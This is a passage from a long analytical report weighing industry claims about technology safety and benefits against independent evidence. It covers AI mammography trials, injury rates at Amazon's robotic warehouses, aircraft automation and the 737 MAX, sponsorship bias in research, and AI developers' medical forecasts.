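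The older software had also performed respectably in a well-organised programme. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) had the mammograms of about 28,000 women in England read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist using computer-aided detection. Each method found about 87% of the cancers detected, though the single reader with software recalled slightly more healthy women. An English hospital could at least have saved a radiologist's time by using the software in place of the second reader. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, clinics had no second reader to replace and added the software to the single reading.

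The timing of testing also differed. American regulators approved computer-aided detection based on studies like R2's, Medicare agreed to pay for it, and most clinics had it before researchers showed that it did not increase cancer detection. Epic's customers switched on the sepsis model before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it. In Sweden, by contrast, the researchers randomised women from the start and checked safety before they finished recruiting.

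Unlike the Swedish software, some newer software was already in use when it was studied. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports on radiologists in Germany who were using a program from the company Vara. They found about 18% more cancers with it. Vara employees were among the researchers, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. Statistical adjustment can remove some of the bias from that choice, but less reliably than random assignment. The German result is still believable because it is close to the Swedish one.

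MASAI tested one version of one product in one region, but hospitals tend to buy the current version. The Norwegian researchers compared the trial's version of Transpara with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it was no better at identifying future interval cancers.

England is now running a larger trial before deciding whether to adopt such software nationally. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a cost of £10 million and nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment had begun. With more than six times as many women as MASAI, the trial should be able to show whether a 12% fall in interval cancers is real,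 if it follows the women for long enough.

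## Injury and accident records from robotic warehouses and automated aircraft

Warehouse injuries and airliner crashes are easier to count than drug injuries, because they normally leave an official record. American employers must log every work injury that needs more than first aid, and governments investigate nearly all serious airline accidents. People have still drawn opposite conclusions from these records, because the result can depend on which events they count and whether they divide by hours, parcels or flights.

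### Robotic and traditional warehouses

In 2014 Amazon presented a warehouse where robots carry tall racks of goods to workers, sparing them miles of walking each day. The company now has more than a million robots and plans to more than double the number of its robotic arms this year, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

Jeff Wilke, then one of Amazon's two chief executives under Jeff Bezos, said of the company's robots in 2019, "They make the job safer." Amazon later supported the claim with figures for 2022, which GeekWire reported. Recordable injuries, which need more than first aid, were 15% less frequent at sites with robots. Lost-time injuries, which keep someone off work for at least a day, were 18% less frequent.

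Earlier records, by contrast, show higher serious injury rates at robotic warehouses. *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (Reveal, 2020) uses weekly injury data that reporters obtained for more than 150 Amazon warehouses, covering 2016–2019. Among warehouses that ship small and medium-sized items, those with robots had a serious injury rate more than 50% higher than those without. According to OnLabor, a union coalition found a similar gap for 2019, with 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54% more than at the others. Both figures are based on Amazon's own injury records, so they are not fully independent.

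According to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020), Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the recovery time Amazon grants workers inflates the numbers. Amazon also told senators that it records injuries more diligently than other companies. Under-recording is common. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the case for robots in hazardous work, cites an estimate that official databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries. But diligent recording could explain a gap between Amazon and its competitors more easily than a gap between Amazon's robotic and non-robotic warehouses.

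None of these comparisons isolates the effect of robots. Amazon may have put robots in its busiest buildings, which would make them look more dangerous than they are. Its 2022 figures for sites without robots may include warehouses for large items, where workers lift heavier goods, which would make robots look safer than they are. Amazon may also have improved the robotic sites after 2019.

### Severe and minor injuries

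*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, which explains much of the disagreement over the robots' safety. The study classed an injury as severe if the worker missed work, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, after which workers often moved to light duty.

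Reveal counted an injury as "serious" if it led to days off or job restrictions. A worker who sprained a wrist and spent a week on light duty would therefore have a serious injury by Reveal's definition but a non-severe one by Ravindran and colleagues' definition.

| Count | Injuries included | Rate at robotic sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal, 2016–2019 | Days off or restricted work | More than 50% higher |
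| Ravindran and colleagues, severe | Missed work | 40% lower |
| Ravindran and colleagues, non-severe | No missed work | 77% higher |
| Amazon, 2022, lost-time | At least a day off | 18% lower |
| Amazon, 2022, recordable | More than first aid | 15% lower |

Only Amazon's figure for all recordable injuries is hard to reconcile with the others. If robots cut severe injuries by 40% and raise minor ones by 77%, total injuries fall only if a traditional warehouse has more than about 1.9 severe injuries for every minor one (0.77 ÷ 0.40). If it has equal numbers of each, the total rises by 18.5%.

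A total injury count treats a broken leg and a sore wrist as equal, so robots might reduce overall harm even while the count rises. Counting only lost-time injuries is an unreliable way to measure severity, because an employer can lower that count by giving injured people light work. In its reply to a Senate investigation, Amazon reported that lost-time injuries in the United States fell by 75% from 2019 to 2023, while all recordable injuries fell by 28%. The larger fall in lost-time injuries could mean that injuries became milder or that more injured people stayed at work.

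### How a faster pace adds injuries

A robot that brings the shelf to the worker removes long walks and some heavy lifting. It also removes the pauses between items. According to Reveal, pickers at traditional sites had to take and scan about 100 items an hour, compared with up to 400 at robotic ones. The risk to a worker is the product of two rates:

injuries per hour = injuries per item × items per hour

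If robots halve the injury risk of handling each item but a worker handles three times as many items per hour, the worker's hourly risk rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Amazon's claim of fewer injuries per parcel and a union's claim of more injuries per shift could then both be true. Official US injury rates use hours worked, which is the right measure for someone deciding whether to take the job.

Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to the faster pace of work. The increase was especially large around the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. In online posts, workers at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting", but some reported targets two to three times as high as those at traditional sites. Busy periods also bring overtime and inexperienced temporary staff, so pace is probably not the only cause.

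ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* describes Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study of two temporary pandemic policies that gave workers more time off and suspended discipline for missing speed requirements. Analysts found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. Executives refused, partly because of the possible effect on productivity.

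These details come from the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which the majority staff wrote under Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of Amazon. Amazon replied that its economists had found Soteria's methods flawed. It also pointed out that a Washington state judge, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling lends serious support to Amazon's position, but it does not establish that the pace is safe.

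Amazon also argues, less convincingly, that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as deliveries became faster, but they fell instead. Delivery times are a poor measure of how fast people in the warehouse work, because Amazon says in the same reply that faster delivery comes from storing products closer to customers, not from "pushing people harder".

### Robots in factories

Factory robots have a better record. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues compared injury rates in US areas whose industries had adopted robots to different degrees. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (EHS Today, 2024) gives that increase as 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers. In a 2020 version of the study, Gihleb and colleagues put the reduction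 at 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, and found no effect in sectors with few industrial robots.

The researchers also found that disability fell by 5% among German workers with a similar increase in exposure. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reports that in the United States, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered applications for disability insurance by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. The drop was largest among people aged 55 to 64, whose bodies are the most likely to be worn down by physical work.

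A factory welding robot usually takes over the whole dangerous task, and people stay outside its fence. Amazon's shelf-carrying robots take over the walking, but a person still reaches for and grasps the goods, at a pace the machines make possible. This difference could explain why the two kinds of robot have such different injury records. Newer robots that pick goods themselves may bring warehouses closer to the factory pattern.

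Gihleb and colleagues found more mental health problems and more deaths related to drugs or alcohol in US areas with more robots, even though factories were safer. Factory injury logs would not include people who lost work to a robot.

### Amazon's injury targets

Amazon has also set itself injury targets that outsiders can check. According to Reveal, it aimed to cut its injury rate by 20% in 2018 and by 5% in 2019, but the rate rose in both years. Amazon (2021) then announced a health and training programme intended to halve recordable injuries by 2025.

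In its report for 2025, Amazon says that the recordable injury rate in its US warehouses was 39% lower than in 2019. Applying that fall to the Senate committee's figure for 2019 gives about 5.5 injuries per 100 workers in 2025. But 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017, so how close Amazon came to its goal depends on which year the reduction is measured from.

| Starting year | Injuries per 100 workers | Fall by 2025 | Realisation ratio |
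|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.3 | 24% | 0.49 |
| 2019 | 9.0 | 39% | 0.78 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 17% | 0.33 |

The natural starting point is 2020, the last full year before the announcement. Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining slow workers that year, so the rate may have been unusually low. The Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, calculated in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that Amazon's 2024 rate was still more than 80% above the goal.

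Comparisons with other companies depend just as much on the benchmark. Amazon recorded 6.5 injuries per 100 workers in 2023 and compared itself with the average of 5.4 for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees. But Amazon employs almost 80% of the workers in such warehouses, so its own injuries largely determined that average. Without Amazon the average was 3.8, according to a workers' advocacy group cited by The Nation (2024), which made Amazon's rate 71% higher than its peers' instead of about 20%.

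### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Aircraft makers also publish accident rates. Airbus's annual *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* divides jets into four generations. The third, from the early 1980s, introduced electronic displays and computers that manage navigation. In the fourth, which began with the Airbus A320 in 1988, computers carry out the pilot's commands and block manoeuvres that would stall or overstress the aircraft. Airbus puts the fourth generation's recent rate at roughly 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights or lower, at most about half the third generation's. It reports that fatal accidents due to loss of control fell by at least three-quarters from the third generation to the fourth.

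These protections plausibly reduce accidents, since they directly address stalls. But newer jets also have better engines and weather radar, and wealthy airlines with good training buy more of them. The categories also favor Airbus. Nearly all the jets it now sells are fourth-generation, while Boeing's best-selling 737 is classed as third-generation because it lacks the protections. In Boeing's accident statistics, the 737 models delivered from the late 1990s have had fatal crashes at about the same rate as the A320 family. The protections may therefore explain less of the difference between generations than Airbus implies.

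Both companies count accidents per flight, which is usually fairer than counting them per hour, because most accidents happen near take-off or landing. Suppose two types of aircraft each have one fatal accident per 10 million flights, but one flies for two hours at a time and the other for eight. The long-distance aircraft would look four times as safe per hour.

### Terrain warnings

Pilots often used to fly undamaged aircraft into mountains, usually in cloud or darkness. From the mid-1970s, US regulators required large airliners to carry a device that measured the aircraft's height above the ground and sounded an alarm if that height fell too fast. The device measured only the distance to the ground below, so it could miss a cliff ahead. In 1996 the equipment maker AlliedSignal, now part of Honeywell, introduced an enhanced version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map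 of the world's terrain.

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the enhanced terrain warning system compulsory in 2000, government analysts reviewed past crashes and judged that it could have prevented nearly all of them. Like R2's estimate for mammography software, this judgment assumed that people would respond to the warnings, but it has held up far better. Large jets hit terrain several times a year worldwide in the early 1990s, but less than once a year on average in the 2010s.

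Other changes also helped reduce crashes into terrain. Satellite navigation and moving maps made it harder for crews to get lost, controllers gained their own low-altitude alarms, and airlines taught safer ways to descend. The terrain warning system therefore should not get full credit for the decline. But it addresses this type of accident unusually directly, and such crashes remained more common among smaller aircraft, many of which lacked the system.

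The exceptions mostly involved crews who did not act on the warning. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit a mountain after the captain switched off the terrain warning, apparently believing the map was wrong. All 45 people on board died. Pilots usually obey these alarms because, unlike many hospital drug alerts, they are rarely false and the correct response is simply to climb.

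### The safety assessment of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

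Boeing had to forecast what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. For normal flight, it rated such a failure "major", two steps below "catastrophic". US certification guidance lets a major failure occur as often as about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moves the tail. Boeing's analysis allowed them about four seconds to react, according to a 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee.

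In a 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond if the tail moved unexpectedly. It found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. A faulty sensor would also shake the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings, so pilots would have several apparent problems to diagnose at once. House investigators found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic.

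On 28 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading, and the MCAS flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, suggested switching off the stabilizer motor. The next day, a different crew on the same aircraft countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died.

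In March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. Boeing and the FAA had already told pilots how to respond, and the crew did switch off the motor that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer back by hand. They switched the motor on again, MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

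Bad maintenance and the crews' decisions contributed to the crashes, as Boeing's defenders have said. But Boeing had forecast that ordinary crews would cope with ordinary faults, and crews lost the aircraft on two of the three affected flights. The MAX fleet had made well under a million flights by the second crash, which gave it a fatal accident rate at least ten times that of other modern jets.

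Boeing had a financial reason to prefer its assumption. A more serious rating would have made it harder to rely on one sensor, and new training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The company also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most of the pilots it relied on to handle a failure didn't know the system existed.

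### Compulsory reporting and independent investigation

Outsiders could establish all this because of rules that applied before the crashes. Under an international convention, the country where an airliner crashes must investigate to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. Flight recorders preserve a record of the aircraft's movements and the crew's conversation. The manufacturer can advise the investigators but does not control what they publish. In the United States, the NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator that approved the design.

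Warehouses have only part of aviation's system for recording and investigating accidents. Employers must report injuries to the government, but they write the logs themselves, and no agency routinely investigates how each injury happened. The news outlet Reveal needed leaked records to report on warehouse injuries, and Senate staff complained that Amazon gave them only 285 documents in 18 months. Hospitals and AI developers have no equivalent of a flight recorder for investigators to rely on after every serious failure.

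After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not change the design. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the faulty software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed a little over four months after the first.

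## Differences between sponsored and independent studies

Researchers in medicine, education and criminology have sorted hundreds or thousands of studies by who ran or paid for them and compared the results. These comparisons are a better guide to how much sponsored and independent findings usually differ than the 737 MAX or Epic's sepsis alarm, which are well known because they went wrong. Most of the comparisons show sponsorship bias, although they disagree about its size and even more about its cause.

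### Drug and device trials

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) is a report from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

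| Finding | Papers | How often in sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favorable result on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Favorable overall conclusion | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

These ratios describe how often a study favored the product, not how large a benefit it found. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Nineteen of the papers examined the size of the benefit, but they reported it in such different ways that Lundh and colleagues could not combine the results.

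The row on harms matters most for claims about safety, but its interval is too wide to show much. Sponsored studies could report favorable results on harms anywhere from a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often.

The sponsored studies were at least as well conducted as the others by the usual standards. They assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about equally well, and more often kept patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient received. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias can't explain the gap. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, still cites their review as evidence on industry funding.

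Smaller reviews sometimes find no significant gap. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, found that the main result was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The first figure is 1.26 times the second, almost exactly Cochrane's ratio, so the review probably had too few trials to detect a gap of the usual size.

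### The same drugs with different funders

Trials that compare two companies' drugs cast doubt on the idea that sponsors get better results only because they have better products or pay only for trials they expect to succeed. If each of two rivals finds its own drug better than the other's, they can't both be right. Yet according to UCSF's *Industry funding changes study results, research shows* (2012), Lundh said that when a company paid for such a trial, its own drug usually came out ahead.

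Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured this using trials of psychiatric drugs, because different funders have often tested the same pair of drugs against each other. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

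Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's measured advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved. That gap is 49% of the average advantage, which was 0.35. Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drug against the same competitor, so differences in drug quality can't explain the gap. Controlling for how long the drug had been on the market reduced it to 0.14.

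The 49% is a little too high as an estimate of the difference between sponsored and independent research. Some of the comparisons are between rival companies, where one funder has a reason to make a drug look good and the other to make it look bad. The gap was 83% in those comparisons and 39% for drug pairs with at least one trial that neither company had sponsored. Only 54 of the trials had no sponsor with a stake in the result, so even the 39% estimate depends on fairly few independent studies.

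Oostrom also found that companies test better drugs than academic and government researchers do, and test them against weaker competitors. Simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials don't separate these two effects from bias.

### Teaching programmes and crime prevention

Publishers of teaching programmes have a similar interest in good results, because US law encourages schools to buy products that research supports. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared effect sizes from the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal archive of education research. An effect size is the difference in scores between pupils with and without a programme, relative to the normal spread of scores. For the same programme, effects were 1.7 times as large in studies that the developer ran or paid for as in independent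 studies.

The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes a 2019 draft of this work, which covered 96 independent and 73 developer studies of reading and mathematics programmes. Only 18 programmes had studies of both kinds, so the ratio of 1.7 is less certain than one might expect from the size of the archive. It is in the same direction as Oostrom's result and somewhat larger.

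Criminologists have found the same pattern. They reviewed 50 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others), 12 of which had tested whether evaluators' influence over the programme they were assessing affected the results. Eleven of those 12 found larger benefits when evaluators had influence. The criminologists then pooled 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop people offending. Effects were consistently and substantially larger in trials whose evaluators had great influence over the treatment.

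Eisner (2009) suggested that developers' conflicts of interest might explain such results. He compared developers' and independent trials of four prevention programmes, including one against bullying and one against drug use in schools. The independent evaluators found much smaller effects. Sherman and Strang (2009) replied in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* with a counterexample from their own work on restorative justice, in which offenders typically meet their victims to discuss the harm they did. Independent researchers analysed eight trials and found more benefit than Sherman and Strang had found in the four they analysed themselves.

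Seven of the eight trials took place in Britain, where the evaluation was not fully independent. The evaluators' draft report measured whether offenders were convicted again. Sherman, a developer of the programme, thought this measure was biased against it and suggested also counting how many times they were convicted. The evaluators added that analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials, although no single trial had a statistically significant result. The suggestion may well have been right, since a burglar who commits two burglaries instead of ten has improved. But the clearest evidence of success came from a measure that a developer had proposed, and Sherman and Strang point out that reports almost never disclose such details.

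### How a sponsor can influence results without fraud

A sponsor doesn't have to falsify anything to get a favorable result. It can release only some of its studies. Suppose a device truly prevents 10% of injuries and its maker runs six honest trials, which by chance show changes from an increase of 5% to a reduction of 25%:

−5%, 0%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 25% (average 10%)

If the maker publishes only the best three, readers will see an average reduction of 20%, twice the true figure. A reviewer who checked each published trial separately would find nothing wrong. This may be why Cochrane's standard checks did not explain the gap.

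The evidence for selective publication is good. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the published ones, most of the sponsorship effect disappeared. The effect was also smaller for trials that researchers had registered publicly in advance, which makes it harder to hide a failure. It fell after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration, though other rules and attitudes were changing at the same time.

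Selective publication seems common in education too. *A framework for learning from null results* notes that studies commissioned by the US government are published whatever the results, while developers are more likely to seek publication when their studies succeed. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that a developer might "brand a failed trial a ‘pilot’ and file it away".

The choice of participants can also produce a favorable result. The Hechinger Report describes a reading study that left out struggling pupils who did not finish the programme but kept struggling pupils in the comparison group. Pfizer, which sold the competing antidepressant Zoloft, paid for a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort and concluded that it did not work for major depression. An earlier independent review had found that it helped people with mild to moderate depression. Critics complained that Pfizer's patients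 were too ill for a fair test, since even the herb's keenest supporters did not expect it to cure serious depression. Both findings could be correct, but the negative one was more useful to Pfizer.

Developers often choose the measure of success as well. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises Cheung and Slavin's analysis of 645 education studies, in which effects were about twice as large on tests that the experimenters had made themselves. A publisher's own test may measure exactly what its programme teaches, but it is misleading when a school buys the programme to raise scores on a different test.

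A study's time window can affect its results as much as the choice of measure. Epic's sepsis model looked far more accurate when researchers included scores from after sepsis began. Missing data require assumptions, which can favor a company even when a regulator makes them. NHTSA, for example, counted Teslas' unknown mileage as zero.

Sponsors can influence how researchers describe their results. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. Readers can avoid this bias by looking at the numbers instead of the conclusions, but they can't correct for trials they don't know about.

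It is often hard to find out who made these choices. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) with each other or with other drugs. Of the 95 trials that declared industry funding, only 20 disclosed the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped write the paper. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends describing the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of a trial.

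### Better delivery when the developer is present

Developers can offer a credible alternative explanation, which criminologists call the high-fidelity view. A programme may actually work better when its developers are present, because they know how it should work and will notice when staff skip a step. Independent researchers may test a badly delivered version.

This explanation can't account for much of the gap in drug trials. A pill contains the same substance whoever pays for the trial, and in the trials Oostrom studied, neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. The dosage, trial length and patient characteristics that Oostrom could observe explained almost none of the gap, while unpublished trials explained most of it. A company might still monitor patients more closely or choose those more likely to keep taking the pills.

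The evidence from education is less clear. Wolf and colleagues found evidence that programmes evaluated by developers were not simply more effective than others, which counts against the better-product explanation but doesn't rule out better delivery. In later work on 373 studies (EdCentral describes the sample), Wolf found larger effects on tests made by people with a possible stake in the programme, and differences in delivery did not seem to be the reason. Delivery therefore probably doesn't explain the part of the developers' advantage that comes from using their own tests, though it could explain some of the rest.

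In crime prevention, it is still unclear why developers' studies of their own programmes tend to report better results than independent studies. Sherman and Strang note several possible explanations. Developers may choose to work with police forces or schools they already know are competent. Independent evaluators can also be biased, because a researcher who debunks a popular programme may attract more attention than one who confirms it works.

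In a 1970s experiment on police patrols in Kansas City, independent evaluators overstated a null result. They reported that extra patrols had no effect on crime. Robberies fell substantially, but with only 15 patrol areas the drop was not statistically significant. About two decades later, a trial with 110 high-crime locations found that patrols did reduce crime. The evaluators' error could have come from poor statistics as easily as from hostility to the program.

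The high-fidelity view offers buyers limited reassurance. If a programme works well only when its inventor supervises it, the developer's study is honest but describes conditions that few customers will have. RAND's forecast for electronic health records had this problem because it drew on successful installations.

### Medical software and AI benchmarks

Comparisons for AI products are fewer and smaller. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of software that detects fractures on X-rays. Without a human reader, the software found 94% of fractures in four industry-funded studies and 89% in eleven others. It correctly cleared 86% of patients without fractures in the industry-funded studies and 90% in the others.

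The industry-funded studies did not show more accurate software overall. If 300 of 1,000 patients had a fracture, software that performed as it did in those studies would find 15 more of the fractures than software in the other studies, but would also raise 28 more false alarms. A company that advertised only the additional fractures found would make its product look better than it was. Husarek and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and with only four industry-funded studies, they could easily be due to chance.

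*Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kakazu, Assis and colleagues, 2025) found no link between company involvement and the size of the benefit from digital therapy for insomnia. It examined 28 comparisons, 12 of which had some company involvement. The trials with company ties were more often of low methodological quality, unlike the sponsored studies in Cochrane's review. But the results varied so much that the analysis could have missed a very large bias. The 95% interval, calculated from its figures, extends roughly 1.3 on either side of the observed difference, which is more than the average benefit of 1.06.

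Many products have little independent research to compare with sponsored studies. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial programs for analysing eye images. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and seven of the programs had no peer-reviewed evidence.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included a third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, the developers had copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports, so an apparent lead could come from different test conditions. No one appears to have pooled developers' benchmark scores with independent scores for the same models, so the average gap is unknown.

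### Predictions made before a trial

All these comparisons concern completed studies, whereas an industry forecast describes something that hasn't happened yet. Clinical trials also contain forecasts, because researchers have to state how large an effect they expect to decide how many patients to recruit. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size* (Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers, 2025) compared these expectations with the results of 50 trials that a Dutch ethics committee had approved.

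The expected effect was too large in 40 of the 50 trials. The median expected effect was 0.60 standard deviations, and the median result was 0.43. Overestimation was typically small or absent in the 15 industry-sponsored trials, and more of the excess came from the 35 trials that doctors and academics had started themselves.

Drug companies may forecast their drugs' effects carefully because mistakes cost them money. A company that expects too large an effect will recruit too few patients, and may then fail to show that a useful drug works. A late-stage trial costs an average of $35 million, according to Oostrom. A trade body that publishes too high a forecast of lives saved faces no such loss, and may have gained the law or subsidy it wanted long before anyone can check the forecast.

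The Dutch result may also make industry forecasts look more accurate than they were. Jansen and colleagues excluded 31 of the 86 eligible trials because they could find no report of the main outcome, which would favor industry if companies were more likely than academics to withhold disappointing results. With only 15 industry trials, a few unreported failures could change the finding.

Public forecasts leave their sponsors much more freedom than trials. In a trial, a company can choose which patients to study and which results to emphasise, but it can't decide how many patients recover. KPMG, by contrast, could assume that technology would halve the accidents due to human error. In the Chamber of Progress estimate for California, the choice of adoption scenario alone changed the number of lives saved by a factor of ten, far more than the ratio of 1.7 that Wolf and colleagues found between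 developers' and independent studies. A sponsor can also commission several forecasts and publish the one it likes best, which may be the lowest if the sponsor opposes a rule.

Independence removes only part of the error in a forecast. In the Dutch study, academics overestimated the effects of their own trials, and US regulators often overestimated the benefits of their rules. If independent forecasters are also too optimistic, a sponsored forecast can agree with theirs and still be much too high.

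## Tests of AI developers' claims about benefits and safety

Most forecasts by AI developers are too recent to compare with outcomes. Predictions that diseases will be cured, clinical studies that developers paid for, and statements that a model is safe enough to release need different tests. By December 2026, outsiders had checked a few of the studies and safety statements, but almost none of the medical forecasts had reached their target dates.

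### Forecasts of medical progress

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the progress biologists would have made "over the next 50-100 years into 5-10 years". The period starts when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defined partly as being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, so the period would end between 2031 and 2036 at the earliest. It may not have started yet. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, thought it unlikely that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research.

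Amodei's main prediction has no usable baseline, because nobody will observe how far biologists would have got by 2100 without AI. His remarks on cancer are easier to check. He wrote that reductions of 95% or more in deaths and new cases seemed possible. US cancer death rates have been falling by nearly 2% a year, or about 18% over a decade, so even a reduction far short of 95% would stand out from that trend. But because he wrote only that the reductions seemed "possible", he could deny having been wrong if they didn't happen, as could the forecasters of driverless cars who wrote "could".

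Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. In January 2025 he hoped to have such drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year, and a year later he changed the date to the end of 2026. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that an end to disease might be possible "within the next decade or so". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the White House in January 2025 that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate", but did not name a disease or a year.

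| Statement | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 | 2031–2036 at the earliest | Not due |
| Hassabis: AI-designed drugs in trials | End of 2025 | Missed, then moved to the end of 2026 |
| Hassabis: possible end of disease | About 2035 | Not due |
| Altman: diseases cured at an unprecedented rate | No date | Cannot be scored |

The only missed date is a minor one, since a year's delay is short compared with Tesla's on self-driving. A drug that enters trials has not yet helped anyone, and roughly nine in ten such drugs never reach the market.

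Developers have done better at predicting what their models could do. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems "that can figure out novel insights", and he was right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two open problems in the physics of black holes among those its new models solved. But a capable model helps patients only if it changes what clinicians do and that change improves patients' health. Researchers have tested both steps in Kenya.

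### The OpenAI and Penda Health study

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most patients. Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to open a red warning but can then ignore it.

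In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits that took place between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the AI decision-support tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

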